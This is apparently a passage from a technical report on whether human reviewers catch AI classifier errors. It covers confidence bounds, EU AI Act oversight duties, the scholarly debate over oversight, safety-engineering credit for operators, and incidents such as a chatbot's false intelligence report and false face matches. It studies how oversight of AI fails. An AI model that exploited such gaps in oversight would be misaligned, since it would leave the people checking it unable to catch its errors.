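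If four of 1,000 final decisions are wrong, the measured error rate is 0.4%. The 95% upper bound is about 0.9%, the error rate at which four or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time.

| Errors in 1,000 final decisions | Measured error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

This is the same kind of calculation as the bound on accepted cases and is just as rigorous, but its assumptions hold for less time. A classifier that nobody updates will give the same answer to the same scan next year, while reviewers get tired, learn, lose skill, change jobs and come to trust the system more. The 0.9% is valid only for the same staff, workload and mix of cases, so a hospital that loses two radiologists or doubles its caseload has to test again.

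The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but one careless reviewer can make several. If ten reviewers each judge 100 of the 1,000 cases, and results for any two cases with the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.01, a standard correction reduces the effective sample size to about 500. The upper bound then rises from 0.9% to about 1.3%. Using more reviewers with fewer cases each reduces this problem.

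A hospital can save some retesting by bounding the two parts of a deferral system separately. Suppose the classifier makes no errors in 3,000 accepted cases, and reviewers get 60 of 1,000 deferred cases wrong. At 97.5% confidence for each, the upper bounds are about 0.12% and 7.7%. If 30% of cases go to reviewers, the bound for the whole system is

0.7 × 0.12% + 0.3 × 7.7% ≈ 2.4%

If each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The hospital has to repeat only the test of deferred cases when the staff change, but both tests when the case mix changes.

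Missed cases are the hardest to bound. Showing that the whole system misses at most 1% of bleeds takes about 300 scans with bleeds, none of them missed. If 1% of scans show a bleed, getting those 300 means testing about 30,000 ordinary cases. For a classifier working alone, a tester can collect 300 scans with bleeds instead, because the classifier's output for one scan does not depend on how common bleeds are in the rest. With people in the system, testing only on scans with bleeds can understate the miss rate, because people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are common.

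A hospital that can't test 30,000 cases can still use 1,000 ordinary ones to bound the system's overall error rate. But only about ten of those would be bleeds, and even if the system caught all ten, it could still be missing a quarter of bleeds in general.

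## Deciding how much to rely on review: legal duties, safety practice and recorded failures

A hospital that has measured how well its reviewers catch errors still has to decide whether they catch enough. European law will soon require human oversight of many safety-critical classifiers, but it sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. Safety engineers in the chemical industry have a more useful convention, which limits how much protection they can claim from a person responding to an alarm.

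### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act splits its oversight duties between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
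- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The legal duty on automation bias is only to keep people aware of it. Awareness is a weak safeguard, because people in the warning experiments described earlier could estimate an AI's error rate fairly well and still follow its wrong advice.

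The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Police may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a face match from recorded images, though an officer who glances at the match and agrees with it might satisfy that wording.

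Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months is far too short to measure a catch rate in breast screening, where some missed cancers are found only at the next round three years later. The logs also do not have to include the reviewer's first judgment, which is needed to measure automation bias.

### The two-person check

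Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although these are the areas where a false match can most easily lead to someone being detained.

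Multiplying miss rates overstates how much a second reviewer helps. In the face-matching experiment, volunteers accepted 21% of the false matches that the algorithms rated most similar. If two people's errors were unrelated, both would accept 4.4% of these pairs. But if a third of the pairs were close lookalikes that 45% of people accepted, and people accepted 9% of the rest, the average would still be 21%, and two people would both accept 7.3%.

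The two-person check can also discard many correct matches. The volunteers recognised 67% of the true matches, so if their errors were independent, two volunteers would both confirm only 45%. Trained staff might do better, but a deployer should measure how many true matches they confirm before adopting the check.

The two people may not be very independent either. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of them to be the person operating the system. That person might have run the search and already have a suspect in mind.

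### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Older guides to the Act give the previous start date, August 2026.

| System | Duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
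| Products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date, with no significant design change since | No date, unless intended for public authorities, which have until 2 August 2030 |

The exemption for existing systems covers every unit of the same type and model. A private clinic could therefore buy a scan-reading tool in 2031 and owe none of these duties if the first unit went on sale before August 2028 and the design has not changed significantly.

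The Commission can also limit Article 14 for some Annex I products if the rules for that industry already offer equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, a maximum wrong override rate or a test that reviewers must pass. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on both articles, and standards bodies are working on technical standards, so numerical limits might come later. For now, a deployer could comply with the wording even if its reviewers caught almost no errors.

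### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has argued that oversight rules of this kind can do harm. He draws on 41 policy documents from around the world, according to a summary by Sterz and colleagues. The rules assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but there is little evidence that they reliably can. If they can't, review mainly makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human reviewer, and so keep a system it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it.

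Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but they point to cases where operators did catch errors. They argue that oversight can work if the reviewer has power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. These four conditions rule out some sham arrangements, such as a stop button that doesn't work or staff who routinely ignore the reviewer's decisions. The conditions also affect who is to blame, because a reviewer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent an error isn't morally responsible for it.

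Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also argue that one person checking individual outputs is often not enough, and that someone else should watch the system's results over weeks or months while a third person enforces the rules. That would help in cases like the heart-sound experiment, where most reviewers didn't report that the AI had got worse.

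These replies show that human oversight isn't bound to fail, but Green has the better argument about what a rule should require. The replies do little to defend a rule that requires oversight without requiring evidence that it works, and Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. The conditions for effective oversight are also hard to check without a test. The breast screening readers in the eye-tracking study had authority, long experience and presumably good intentions, but they still overlooked 61% of the cancers that the AI tool missed. Sterz and colleagues could say that the readers lacked the necessary knowledge of the situation, but nobody would have known this without measuring the catch rate.

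### Narrow tools and general-purpose models

Writing about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review can work for narrow AI tools but is incoherent for many uses of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. A narrow tool produces a score or a label, and its developers have measured its error rate. The officer only has to check whether the answer makes sense given everything else the officer knows, not how the tool reached it.

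A general-purpose model might instead write a summary of the evidence about a suspect. To find a mistake in the summary, the officer has to know what a correct one would contain. An officer who already knows this doesn't need the model. Otherwise, the officer has to redo the work that the model was meant to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot have both the full time saving and meaningful review.

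This is too strong as a general rule, because checking is sometimes much quicker than writing. An officer can compare a quoted number plate with the original record in seconds. But that check won't reveal that the model left out a witness who saw a different car, and omissions could be the most serious errors.

Their account of narrow tools is also too optimistic for some classifiers. It fits a physician who knows that a patient will refuse a blood transfusion, but not a radiologist who has to decide, from the same image alone, whether the classifier read it correctly. Narrow tools make it possible to measure how well review works, but the measurements have often been poor.

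Relins and Birks would also treat any tool built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow its task. This seems unnecessarily strict for a classifier. If a language model can answer only "threat" or "no threat", a developer can test it on cases with known answers, like any other classifier. Their concern applies more clearly when the model also writes a persuasive explanation for the reviewer.

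### How safety engineers credit a human response

Chemical plants have long relied on people to respond to alarms, and their engineers need a number for how often those people will fail. In layer of protection analysis, a standard method of estimating risk, engineers multiply the frequency of a fault by the chance that each safeguard against it fails:

frequency of harm = frequency of fault × P(first safeguard fails) × P(second safeguard fails) × …

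Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once every 10 years, an operator who hears the alarm fails to fix the problem one time in 10, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. The reactor will then burst about once every 10,000 years, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year.

The operator's one in 10 is a convention. Engineers commonly credit a person's response to an alarm with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, although some companies allow more for a simple action with plenty of time. To claim even the tenfold reduction, a plant normally has to meet several conditions:

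- The operator has enough time to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act before any harm occurs. Companies often require at least ten minutes.
- The alarm and the operator's response do not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem.
- The operator has written instructions for this alarm and has practised following them.

If the plant fails to meet one of these, the engineers should give the operator no credit at all.

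A reviewer with catch rate k reduces the errors they see by a factor of 1 / (1 − k), so a tenfold reduction requires a catch rate of 90%. The table applies this formula to some of the experiments described earlier.

| Reviewers and errors | Catch rate | Reduction in those errors |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, wrong mammogram categories | 20% | 1.2 times |
| Breast screening readers, missed cancers | 39% | 1.6 times |
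| Heart sounds, recommendation shown first | 65% | 2.9 times |
| Volunteers, most similar false face matches | 79% | 4.8 times |
| Volunteers, least similar false face matches | 91.5% | 12 times |

Only the last group reached a tenfold reduction, and those volunteers also rejected about a third of the true matches. A designer who assumed a tenfold reduction from an untested review stage would therefore probably overstate its protection severalfold.

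The chemical plant's alarms help explain the difference. They alert the operator to a fault, but when a classifier misses a bleed, it marks the scan as clear and the reviewer has to notice the error without a warning. The software checks suggested earlier, such as one that flags scans from an unfamiliar scanner, could provide a warning.

Independence is also hard to achieve. A reviewer who has the patient's history and records a judgment before seeing the prediction is much more independent than one who looks only at the areas the classifier has marked. Even so, the reviewer and the classifier may both make errors on the same blurred scans. For the same reason, two reviewers who look at the same screen shouldn't count as two separate tenfold reductions.

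Plant operators train by practising their response to particular faults. The closest equivalent for a reviewer is practice on the classifier's past errors. A general course on AI is a poor substitute, as the trial with physicians trained in AI showed.

A more defensible approach gives an untested review stage no credit and bases the credit for a tested one on how many planted errors reviewers catch, using the lower end of the confidence interval for the catch rate. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the interval starts at about 62%, which justifies assuming that review reduces undetected errors by a factor of 2.6.

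A designer can also work backwards from a safety target to the catch rate that review has to achieve:

required catch rate = 1 − target miss rate / classifier's miss rate

Suppose a hospital can accept a system that misses 2% of bleeds, and its classifier misses 5%. If people review every scan that the classifier clears, they have to catch at least 60% of the bleeds it missed. The reviewers in the example above would just meet that requirement. If reviewers caught only 39%, the system would still miss about 3% of bleeds, and the hospital would need a better classifier or another safeguard.

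### Recorded failures

Recorded incidents show where review can fail, sometimes in places that an experiment would not test. They can't be used to estimate how often review catches errors, because most errors and most successful corrections never become public.

**Intelligence report with an undisclosed origin.** *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, as Israel National News (2026) reports in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Aircraft were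 in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

The analyst was the first person who could have caught the error, but passed it on and had AI write up the chatbot's answer in the military's usual intelligence format. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Later readers therefore had less reason to be suspicious.

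In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but the published accounts rest on anonymous sources and don't reveal whether the analyst tried to check the chatbot's answer or what prompted the officials to look again. Without knowing what prompted the second look, the military can't count on someone taking one next time.

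In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had not committed. Face recognition software had matched a still from a shop's security video to an old driving licence photo of him. The police then showed a set of photos, including his, to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video, so this second check repeated the first.

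The software chose Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so it isn't surprising that a person with the same video chose him too. The two identifications gave the police only one source of evidence. An alibi or a phone record could have exposed the mistake, because neither depends on Williams's appearance.

In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, reportedly mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal had not noticed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police then handcuffed and searched the student.

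Any test of the reviewers would count this as a catch, but the false alarm still led armed police to a teenager. The failure was in the message from the reviewers to the people who could act. Designers should therefore measure both how often reviewers correct an error and how often the correction stops the action.

Keating cites a report by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified people as suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that up to 10% of its identifications were wrong. The Israeli military has disputed this account. If reviewers approve every target, they catch none of the system's errors.

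On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US Central Command had created the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school, according to preliminary findings reported by Military Times. AI's role is still unclear, and officials have not said whether a person verified the target. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Ten people checking them around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each. A reviewer who checked the coordinates only against the same old intelligence would have missed the error even with more time.

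### A case where a person caught the error

In 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and took the risk of not reporting an attack to his superiors. He later explained that the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more.

Petrov met the conditions for a useful reviewer unusually well. He had the power to stop the alarm from going further, and he knew something about nuclear strategy that the system did not account for. He also had good reason to believe a real attack was extremely unlikely.

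Petrov's one success is very little evidence that a human in the loop will prevent a disaster, though people often cite it as proof. Even if officers in his position caught only 5% of false alarms, there would be a 5% chance of catching the only one observed. The case also doesn't show that he could tell false alarms from real ones, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision that night.

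### A checklist for accepting a review stage

A designer should claim credit for a review stage in a safety case only if the stage meets every condition in this table. Otherwise, the designer should assume that review catches no errors and ask whether the classifier is safe enough alone.

| Question | Number or record | Condition for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Do dangerous errors reach a reviewer? | Share of missed cases, and separately of false alarms, that go to review | The errors nobody reviews are few enough to meet the safety target on their own |
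| Do reviewers catch them? | Catch rate on the classifier's own errors, from a test with planted errors | The lower confidence limit is at or above the required catch rate |
| Does review do more good than harm? | Follow-up of a sample of changed predictions | Corrections outnumber wrong overrides, after weighting each by the harm involved |
| Is the whole system accurate enough? | Wrong final decisions on ordinary cases, by type of error | The 95% upper bound is below the safety target |
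| Do reviewers have enough time? | Cases per reviewer per hour, in the test and in service | The pace in service is no faster than in the test |
| Is the check independent? | Time-stamped first judgments, and a list of the evidence each reviewer used | Any second reviewer decides before seeing the first one's answer, and has some evidence the classifier lacked |
| Does a correction stop the action? | Timed drills that follow an override to the last person who could act on the alert | No failures in 30 drills, which limits the failure rate to about 10% |
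| Can someone trace the decision? | Model version, source and date of the data, and name of the reviewer | A random sample of 50 cases has no gaps, and every report that used AI is marked |
| Is the evidence still current? | Date of the last test, and a log of changes since then | No major change to the classifier, screen, staff, workload or mix of cases since the test |
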